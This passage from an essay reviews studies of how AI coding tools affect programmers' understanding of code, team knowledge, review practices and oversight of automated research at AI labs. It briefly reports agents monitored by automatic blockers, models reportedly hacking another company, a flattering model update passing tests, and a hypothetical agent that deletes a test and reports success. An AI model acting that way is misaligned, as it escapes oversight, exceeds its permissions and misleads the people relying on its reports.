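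The experimenter then planted errors in the programs, for instance by changing a plus to a minus. Participants looked for four errors in each program they had produced and five in a ready-made program for the task they had only read about.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
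| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Both predictions held. Participants who had used AI kept about 80% of the speed advantage that those who wrote the code by hand had over strangers, and about 60% of the advantage in errors found. Some of this may come from having spent much longer than the strangers thinking about the problem, rather than from knowing the code.

The difference between code written by hand and code written with AI is less certain. The difference in speed only just reached statistical significance, and the test partly measured memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in hand-written programs and 34% of those they found in AI-assisted ones. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign can notice that it has been changed to a minus without understanding the calculation.

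AI saved participants ten minutes of programming, and they later needed only about 30 seconds more to search the program for errors. At this scale, AI appears to save time overall, since participants would have to search the program about 20 times to use up the time they gained. But they also missed more errors, and people who save time can use it to write more programs.

Suppose that programmers work at these speeds for an hour and that every program has four errors. By hand they write about 2.4 programs and later overlook 1.1 errors. With AI they write 4.1 programs and overlook 3.3 errors. This calculation is crude, because real programs don't all have four errors, but it shows how overlooked errors could triple even though programmers know each program only slightly less well.

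Participants do not appear to have spent the time they saved on checking the AI's code. Ten admitted to checking it only superficially, one of whom described his method as "tests pass, zap, done", and the screen recordings show no obvious difference in how participants tested the two kinds of program.

The programs and the AI model were both very small. The researchers ran the model, Qwen3-32B, on their own equipment with its reasoning mode off. In ten trials before the experiment, it never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the description alone, so participants had a reason to read its code. They would have less reason to read a better model's code, but Oertel and colleagues point out that such code might also be closer to what programmers expect and so easier to follow.

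### Extending a program without the agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well students knew their code and could build on it. They asked 54 computer science students to make a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a kind of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. A randomly chosen half had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

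The agent users met more of the requirements and finished sooner. All the students then answered questions about their own programs without access to the code, except for short extracts in some questions.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names used in the program | 70% | 79% |
| Telling their own code from an equivalent version | 59% | 96% |
| Saying what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
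| Predicting the effect of a change | 74% | 75% |

The largest difference, on the questions about equivalent versions, is probably the least important. A student who guessed would get half of these questions right, so agent users barely recognised their own code. But both versions did the same thing, and someone could understand a program well without remembering which one it contained. It is more worrying that agent users were worse at saying what their code was for.

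They were just as good at predicting the effect of a change, which is closer to what builders need. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still understand how a website behaves even if they don't know its code. The second explanation seems more likely to me, because both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

In the last part of the experiment, the students had 20 minutes to extend their games. They had to let a player win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button. Everyone now had the restricted chatbot, including the students who had previously used an agent. Those students started with better programs but scored only about four percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 16 points lower to 20-odd points higher.

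A statistical model splits this small difference into parts. Starting with a better program raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points, but their weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. The remaining 6 or so points came from neither. If an agent user and a chatbot user both finished the first task with games that met 12 of the 15 requirements, the agent user would not be starting with a better program, so we should expect her to do worse on the extension. The result therefore reverses when the researchers take first-task accuracy into account.

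I would not rely much on this reversal. The researchers assigned the tools at random, but they couldn't randomize how well students did on the first task. Nearly anyone could make a good game with the agent, whereas a student who made an equally good one with the chatbot was probably a good programmer. Comparing students with equal first scores therefore tends to compare strong programmers who used the chatbot with average ones who used the agent. The researchers allowed for this with a 12-question test of background knowledge, but such a short test can't remove all the difference in ability.

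The simple comparison between the two groups is safer. The agent gave students a better program to start from, but this did not clearly help them when they had to extend it alone. They also had more code to understand, an average of 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83 for the chatbot users.

The agent users said they understood their code less well, and students' ratings of their own understanding generally agreed with their scores. Oertel and colleagues found a similar agreement, though 18 of the 33 people they asked had given their two programs the same rating. These self-ratings are somewhat more accurate than one would expect from research on the illusion of explanatory depth. Balepur and colleagues' agent users still wanted to use the agent for new tasks, despite knowing that they understood their code less well.

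### Learning a new library

Programmers also need knowledge that carries over from one program to the next, such as how to use a library. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how 52 developers learned Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at the same time. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs, one of which printed a message every second while other functions ran. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half also had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the complete solution if they asked.

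Afterwards, all the developers took a quiz on Trio without using AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and those who had not averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin's paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily have been chance. The assistant did make developers more likely to finish, since four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second program.

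The AI saved so little time partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150 however much they learned. At work, people might put more effort into learning a library they will need again, or less if they have a deadline.

Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for the AI users. For example, a developer who wants Trio to run a function in the background has to pass it the function itself. If she calls the function first and passes its result, Python reports an error. To continue, she has to work out the difference, which is the kind of idea the quiz tested.

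Two findings fit this explanation. The two groups differed most on questions about finding faults and least on questions about reading code, which both groups had done. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said they knew where to look for planted errors because of their earlier mistakes. But the researchers did not control who encountered errors, so other differences between working with and without AI could also explain the scores.

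Typing the code doesn't seem to matter much. Nine of the AI users pasted the assistant's code into their programs and nine retyped it. Those who retyped it took longer but scored about the same on the quiz. This would make sense if people learn from writing a program because they have to decide what to write, since copying a finished answer doesn't require those decisions.

The quiz measured knowledge of the Trio library, not of the programs the developers had just written. A builder could know Trio well without knowing why a colleague used it in a particular place. But someone who doesn't know a library will struggle to judge code that uses it, whether a colleague or an AI wrote that code.

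### Ways of using AI that preserve understanding

The averages hide large differences between people with the same tool. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
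| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three groups averaged about 69% and did as well as the developers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The people who learned more did not take longer overall, because repeatedly asking the assistant to fix code was the slowest method. Only the four who had the assistant write everything saved much time.

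These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions may have been better programmers, or more interested in Trio, and might have scored well anyway. Anthropic therefore says the analysis doesn't show that how people used AI caused the difference in learning.

Other experiments found similar patterns. Oertel and colleagues found that participants were slower to find errors when more of their final program came from the AI, slower when more of the words in their prompts came straight from the task description, and slower still when both were true. Participants who rated themselves as more experienced at programming with AI were also slower.

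In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, 79% of the prompts to the agent copied the requirements. Students who sometimes reworded requirements to name the code elements they wanted to change scored 74% on comprehension, compared with 65% for those who sometimes copied. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78%, and those who let changes through by sending another prompt scored 62%. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the background test, but they still scored below the chatbot users, who averaged about 84% on comprehension, so reviewing code may not fully replace writing it.

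All this evidence is consistent but correlational. To show that one way of using AI teaches more than another, researchers would have to randomly assign people instructions for using it. *Mitigating “Epistemic Debt” in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a rule that would suit such a test. Before using the AI's code, beginners must explain it to a chatbot. The idea comes from software that pupils learn from by teaching it, and the hypothesis is that the extra step restores comprehension without slowing people down much. This seems promising, provided the chatbot can distinguish a real explanation from one that only sounds plausible.

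### Working on code that already exists

Builders who extend a system usually work with code that other people wrote, and AI might be more helpful there because it can navigate unfamiliar code quickly. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to a 3,818-line web application for sports data. The students had 30 minutes for each feature and could use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, only for the second. After each feature, they answered questions about the application, such as what would happen if somebody removed a certain piece of code.

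With Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but their comprehension scores did not improve, even though they were working on the same application for the second time and might have improved through practice alone. However, an experiment with 15 people can easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

The students whose performance gained most from Copilot tended to do better on questions about where to make a change and worse on questions about how the code worked, though neither link was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several at once. If this pattern is real, Copilot helps people find the right place to make a change without helping them understand the code there. The clearest result was that, after writing, students with higher comprehension went back to look at code about 4.7 times as often as the others. Qiao and colleagues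 suggest that this checking may help people understand, but people who understand a program may also know better what to check.

Oertel and colleagues report that Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI among 21 participants. But the participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and they struggled to understand the code or apply what they had learned to new tasks. AI may therefore have little effect on average while still harming some people's learning.

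### Whether the difference lasts

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had 55 students near the start of their degrees solve three programming exercises in C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. They tested the students' memory just after the programming and again 48 hours later. The second test is useful here because a difference that people make up within a day or two would not matter much to builders.

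The ChatGPT users got better marks for their programs, 89% compared with 69% for the other students. But they scored 41% on the first memory test, compared with 53%, and 39% two days later, compared with 52%. Both groups forgot about the same small amount between the tests, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less at the start rather than forgotten faster. In the earlier arithmetic, AI reduced the understanding they gained from each extension (u) but not the fraction they later kept.

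Two days is still a short time, and the students answered the same questions both times, which may have helped them remember. The questions tested recall, including recall of general programming concepts, but not whether students could change their programs. Bergh and colleagues also asked the students how much of the submitted work they considered their own. The ChatGPT users claimed 45% and the others 81%. People may put less effort into keeping up their knowledge of code they don't feel is theirs, though the experiment did not test this.

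### Professionals and current agents

Most of these participants were students, and all worked on small tasks. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use the coding agent Cline to write a script that would find a certain Excel file and copy data from it. The engineers read the request carefully, and most also read the agent's plan. They paid less attention while the agent wrote and ran the code, and two looked around the room. Once the script had produced the right file, they hardly examined how it worked.

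Afterwards, none of the four engineers could say how many functions the script had, and only two could summarise what the first function did. They may not have needed to know, because a script that copies data between files can be checked easily by opening the result, and someone can always write another. But four people and one script are weak evidence of what professionals do with software they have to maintain.

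None of these studies followed professional developers on a large system for months, which would be the best evidence about builders. The difference in comprehension could be greater on such a system, because it has more interactions for a careless reader to miss, and several of Oertel and colleagues' participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the task. But people who return to the same code every week also get many more chances to learn it than they would in an hour.

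The experiments are also limited by their use of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which are all well behind the models that programmers use in October 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning than their chat assistant, because agents require even less of the user. This is plausible, since an agent that rarely fails rarely gives anyone a reason to look at its code. A better agent can also give better explanations, but only some people in these experiments asked for explanations.

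### Is an AI model like a compiler?

This loss of understanding might not matter if AI models become reliable enough. Few programmers read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and we don't think they understand their programs any less for it. Prompts could similarly replace source code, and programmers would then need to understand only the prompt.

This objection is partly right, since builders have never needed to understand every layer of a system. The agent users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment did worst at recognising the exact form of their code, a skill they may no longer need. If they can predict the effect of a change as well as people who wrote the code themselves, they may have kept much of the understanding that matters.

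Programmers can ignore a compiler's output only because the programming language has an exact definition. They can work out from the source code what a program will do, and a correct compiler must produce machine code that does it. A prompt has no exact meaning of this kind.

Suppose a programmer at a library asks an agent to write code that sends a reminder when a book is overdue. A book is due on Sunday, when the library is closed, and the reader returns it on Monday morning. The prompt doesn't specify whether the reader should get a reminder. If the programmer writes the code by hand, she has to decide how to count the days, and she may think of Sundays and ask a librarian. An agent may make the decision without mentioning it, leaving the only record in the code. If the programmer never thought of Sundays, she won't test for them.

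Programmers can also throw away the compiled program, because they can make an equivalent one from the source code. If the library keeps only the prompt, the next version of the agent's code may treat Sundays differently. So the prompt hasn't replaced the source code, and somebody still has to understand the code or test it thoroughly. A more capable agent might ask about Sundays or make a sensible guess, which would help a lot, but it can't know what the library wants if the library hasn't decided.

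A lead programmer who directs other people may be a better comparison than a compiler. She can know why a system has its parts and how they depend on each other, even if she wrote little of it. Someone who directs an agent could know the same kinds of things, and the developers who asked the assistant only about concepts show that people can learn while using AI. But a lead programmer usually developed her judgement by writing programs for years, and she can ask a colleague why he did something. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with more background knowledge understood the agent's code better. If beginners who rely on AI learn less, as Shen and Tamkin found, fewer of them may become good at directing it.

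An exact specification would make the compiler comparison valid, but *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (2026) notes that many requirements are hard to express formally. It proposes that the agent instead list conditions under which its code would be adequate. For the library, one condition might be that it opens every day. A librarian could see at once that this is false, without reading any code. The programmer would then learn that the library closes on Sundays, and she could correct the program before any reader got an undeserved letter. But an agent that had not considered Sundays would leave that condition off its list.

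## Teams and laboratories where AI writes most of the code

Most of the experiments on what programmers retain of AI-written code studied individuals working on small tasks. A team that maintains a product for years also has to keep track of the reasons for decisions made long ago.

### Code, people and records

Storey adds a third kind of debt, intent debt, to the technical debt in a team's code and the cognitive debt in its members' heads. A team has intent debt when its records don't show what the system is for, what limits it has to stay within, or why the builders made it the way they did.

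Suppose an online shop holds back every order above £5,000 that arrives at night. The code is tidy, so there is no technical debt. One engineer remembers that the shop's bank insisted on the rule after a fraud, so there is no cognitive debt either. But nobody wrote the reason down, which is intent debt, and when she leaves, the team has cognitive debt too. If a colleague then asks a coding agent to simplify the ordering code, the agent may remove the rule, because nothing in the code shows that it matters. Storey advises teams to record their reasons when they make a decision. They may never recover a forgotten reason, though they can still tidy the code later.

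Storey argues that AI helps with technical debt, because agents can restructure code and write tests, but that it makes the other two kinds of debt grow faster. Agents tend to accept a vague request and fill in the gaps, so the team may neither think the decision through nor record it. She worries about what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which is accepting an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny. They found that it made people more confident even when the AI was wrong, which would help explain why a team doesn't notice what it is losing. Storey doesn't object to giving a tool a definite job, such as checking spelling.

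The distinction is useful because each debt needs its own remedy. Tidying the code doesn't help anyone understand why the night-time rule exists, and a document that explains it helps only if somebody reads it. Storey offers a way of thinking about software teams, but her main example is the one team of students, and she does not measure how fast any of the three debts grows.

### What practitioners complain about

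Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 writings, of which 58 are articles by practitioners and 11 come from companies or vendors. Some writers complain that developers can't explain code that passes every test and that they have already added to the product. One writer contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Others describe engineers who avoid parts of the code they no longer trust.

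The writers blame the speed at which AI produces code, deadlines, and reviews that have become shallower as the volume of code has grown. Some find that they check AI-written code less because it looks so polished. One points out that the knowledge in an agent's session is lost when the session ends, whereas a departing engineer leaves notes and colleagues who remember what she said. Tavantzis and colleagues suspect a vicious circle, in which developers who understand less depend more on AI for decisions they can't judge, and so understand still less. They say nobody has yet studied whether this happens.

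Several writers propose requiring someone to explain a change before it goes into the codebase. One describes setting up an agent to quiz the developer and block the change until she can answer. Others suggest never generating more code than one can review in a sitting, leaving payments and data deletion to humans, or checking every quarter whether two engineers can explain each file that changes often. Tavantzis and colleagues add that managers should not use such checks to rate individuals, since people would then hide what they don't know.

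This evidence consists of accounts rather than measurements. People who write articles about AI are probably more enthusiastic or more worried than their colleagues, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately don't report how many sources make each complaint. The sources also aren't fully independent. More of them appeared in March 2026 than in any other month, just after a post by Storey spread the term "cognitive debt", and many were replies to that post. The review doesn't test whether the remedies work.

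### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the shared code. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

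| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its early 2025 level. AI probably accounts for only part of this, because other things changed at the company too. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI use had multiplied output by about 1.5. The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

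The percentages understate the increase in code that went in without a human reviewer. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. If the earlier review rates applied in early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests at that time, 11 had no human reviewer, compared with about 99 of the 310 that replaced them. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but mostly because the company had 50% more reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

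AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to be merged after the first review. Reviewers therefore did not treat the AI's work more lightly than other work.

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Lehman would have expected a team that changed its system faster than it could stay familiar with it to run into faults and slow down, but there was no sign of this ten months after the announcement. He and colleagues stress that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality, but it could still be declining gradually.

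The benefit of AI also depended on the age of the code. Adopting it raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories (collections of code) that the company had created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. The reason may be that changing old code requires knowledge that only people have. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the code's age from that of its technology.

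Nobody tested what the company's developers understood. Reviewing each other's code is one way a team spreads knowledge, and these developers did less of it per change. Those who made the changes may have understood them well, in which case the knowledge was just held by fewer people.

### Whether review is thinning elsewhere

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for the same trend in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Compared with pull requests in early 2024, by June 2026 those with traces of AI use were getting 36% as many comments from human reviewers per thousand lines, and those without were getting 46% as many, though some of the latter probably contained AI-written code. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing as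 many comments as before, spread over much more code. About 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI use got a human review, the same share as before.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those by people. These findings can both be true if a minority of pull requests gets a lot of discussion. The number of comments is also a poor measure of how closely people looked, because agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in the popular projects.

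### What Anthropic reports about its own engineers

Companies that develop AI models have gone further than most in letting AI write their code. Nearly everything known about this comes from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

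It also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose that writing a change used to take 60% of an engineer's time and reviewing it 40%. If writing becomes eight times as fast and review stays the same, each change takes

0.6/8 + 0.4 = 0.475

of the time it did before, so the team makes about 2.1 times as many changes. Even if writing took no time at all, it could make only 2.5 times as many. To make eight times as many, it would have to review each change in an eighth of the time, or stop having people review all of them. A company that wants the full benefit of fast writing therefore has a strong reason to cut back on the work through which its engineers learn what the code does.

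Anthropic now has a Claude-based reviewer read every proposed code change before it is merged. The company ran the tool on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, all of which human engineers had missed. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote the faulty code, and the tool may do worse on code that Claude wrote, since a model reviewing its own code could repeat the oversight that caused the bug. Anthropic also does not say how many false alarms the tool would have raised.

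One employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A third missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, because each one had made people a little more aware of what the others were doing. Storey lists the loss of this awareness of who knows what as a sign of cognitive debt. The company selected these remarks from internal discussions, so they show that some of its staff have such experiences but not how many.

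Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much their staff produce and how often people step in to correct an agent, but that no leading laboratory publishes any measure of whether its staff understand the results. The rate of corrections doesn't measure understanding, because an engineer may step in after reading the code and finding a mistake, or only because the program crashed.

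### Supervising work one no longer does

In August 2025, when its models were much weaker, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reported that more than half felt they could completely hand over at most a fifth of their work. They checked the rest, and tended to delegate tasks whose results were easy to verify.

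Some of them worried that they were losing the skills they needed for this checking. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something." A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented beginner, and said that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. The engineer presumably gained that experience by doing such work by hand. Junior staff may get less of that experience, and a senior employee reported getting fewer questions from them because they asked Claude first.

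The amount of work to supervise has grown since. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises. Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition requires the person to correct and approve the work, but not to understand it.

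About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which people examined about 50, or one in 2,000. No staff could read everything that 30,000 agents do, so Anthropic's knowledge of their work depends heavily on whether these programs pick out the right 50. In 2026, laboratories learned of some of their agents' actions only afterwards, the delay that Wiener had warned about. OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked another company, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026).

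### Can checking replace understanding?

If people can't read all the code, they can still verify that it works. Verification is attractive because a test gives the same result whether or not anyone understands the program.

A port, which moves a program from one programming language to another, is well suited to verification because the new program can be checked against the old one. Jarred Sumner's AI-assisted port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is an extreme example from July 2026. It covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. Reading that much code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take nearly 19 days, with no pauses to think. Confidence in a port made this quickly has to come mainly from tests.

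When engineers port a program, they can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the results. If thousands of such tests agree, the new version very probably works in the situations the tests cover. How much this proves about other situations depends on how the engineers chose the tests. If they pick 10,000 cases at random from real use and all of them pass, they can be 95% confident that the program fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. For a program used a million times a day, that still allows up to 300 failures daily. Programmers write tests for problems they have met or thought of, so real test suites are not random samples. A suite may test old problems thoroughly but have no test for a new one, such as a fault that appears only when two things happen at the same moment.

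Tests also can't show that the old program was right, or that anyone can extend the new one. But a port may harm understanding less than it seems to. If the new version keeps the old structure, developers who had a theory of the old program still know which part does what and why. They have to learn how the new language handles the details, but they don't start from nothing, as they would with a new program of the same size.

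New features are harder to verify because there is no old program to compare them with, so somebody has to decide what counts as correct. OpenAI's update that flattered its users passed every test the company required because none measured flattery. An agent can write both the code and its tests, but if it has misunderstood the request, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass. In the online shop, an agent that removed the rule about large orders at night could also remove the test for it and report that everything worked.

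A failed test shows that something is wrong but not how to fix it. This may not matter if an agent can find and repair the fault. If it can't, the engineers need to understand the code after all, and they have to start learning it when there is already a fault to fix.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review cannot replace human understanding unless someone proves it adequate. That standard is reasonable where a mistake could be disastrous, but human review has never met it either. Human review let through all the bugs that Anthropic's tool would have caught. For ordinary software that a company can repair quickly, good tests and an automated reviewer may well be safer than a tired colleague who approves pull requests without comment. Builders would still need to understand enough to decide what the tests should check.

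### When AI helps builders understand

AI could also increase what builders know. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 42% of staff used Claude every day to help them understand existing code, more than used it daily to add new features. Engineers who had avoided unfamiliar parts of the system said they now worked on them. Some chose to spend longer on a task because Claude let them explore more of the code.

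*When AI builds itself* gives an example of how AI help can both aid and hinder understanding. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and a little information about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates the work would normally take two or three days.

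The engineer learned the cause of the crashes sooner than they otherwise would have. But people who search for a bug also learn about the parts of the system they look through, as Anthropic's engineers did when they hunted for the one that made Claude Code forgetful. An engineer who receives only the answer misses most of that. The engineer in this case saved about two days and could have spent an hour of that time reading what Claude had tried. Whether AI improves understanding seems to depend largely on how people use the time it saves, and Anthropic could not determine from its survey where that time went.

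AI can usually explain what a piece of code does by reading it, but the reason for the code often isn't there to read. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues complained that AI then invents a reason and states it confidently. Storey warns teams against having AI write documentation that nobody uses to build understanding, because a full set of documents makes the missing knowledge harder to notice.

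When the AI makes a decision, though, its conversation with the developer may contain a record of what it considered. Some practitioners suggest extracting decisions from these conversations and keeping them with the code. This could leave better records than most human programmers do, since many of the hard questions developers ask about code concern reasons nobody wrote down. Storey also suggests that, because generating code takes little effort, teams could have an agent build a feature again in a different way and compare the versions. Naur thought programmers understand their program's text partly because they know the alternatives they rejected, and the extra versions would give readers some alternatives to look at.

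### Who understands the results of automated research?

AI can also run experiments, which is how researchers learn most of what they know about trained models. In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other.

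The measure of success was

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Suppose these scores are 60% and 80%. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap, which in this example would mean a score of 64.6%. The agents recovered 97%, which would mean a score of 79.4%. They used a combined 800 hours of working time and about $18,000 of computing.

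People had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, but the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. A score of 97% shows that a method works under the test conditions, but not why it works, which somebody has to know to predict whether it will work on a larger model. The Stanford propeller tests had the same limitation, but Durand and Lesley had chosen each propeller themselves and knew what varied from one to the next. A researcher who receives the best of many methods from a group of agents has to read their records to learn how the methods differed.

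The pressure to skip this reading is strongest when people want only a better score. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. An engineer could use the faster code at once and never learn what made it fast. Not knowing would matter only when she wanted to use the same idea elsewhere and had to ask Claude to find it again.

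Humans still have an advantage in choosing directions, though Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and had its models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Researchers presumably learned to choose well by running many experiments themselves. If agents run the experiments instead, the laboratory will have to train its people's judgement some other way.

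Researchers could ask agents to explain their methods as well as improve the score, and could test the explanations by using them to predict the next result. This would take longer than accepting the highest-scoring method, but researchers could apply what they learned to the next model. Agents that can run hundreds of experiments are well suited to checking whether an explanation holds.

### Testing the builders themselves

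Bodkin and colleagues propose that laboratories check directly whether their staff understand what they are building. In their comprehension audits, independent experts would pick a piece of work, such as a new training method or an experiment, and call in the people responsible at short notice. They would have to explain, without an AI's help, the design, the code, the main results and the reasons for their choices. No one person would need to know everything, but each important question would need someone in the room who could answer it. If nobody could, the laboratory would have to hold back anything that depended on the work until its staff had learned enough to answer.

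Auditors would not have to examine every project. If a share p of them would fail and the auditors choose n at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditors who checked 17 would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If one in twenty would fail, they would find one only 58% of the time, and would need to check 90 projects to reach 99%. A widespread loss of understanding would therefore be fairly easy to detect, but a gap in one team could go unnoticed for a long time.

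No laboratory has tried this scheme. The auditors would have to understand the work, and companies in a race may not want to wait for them. Staff might also cram before the meeting, though they would still learn something by doing so. Bodkin and colleagues do not ask staff to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry could. A team could therefore explain its training code, data and rewards perfectly and still be unable to explain a change in its model's behavior, such as why it had started talking about goblins.
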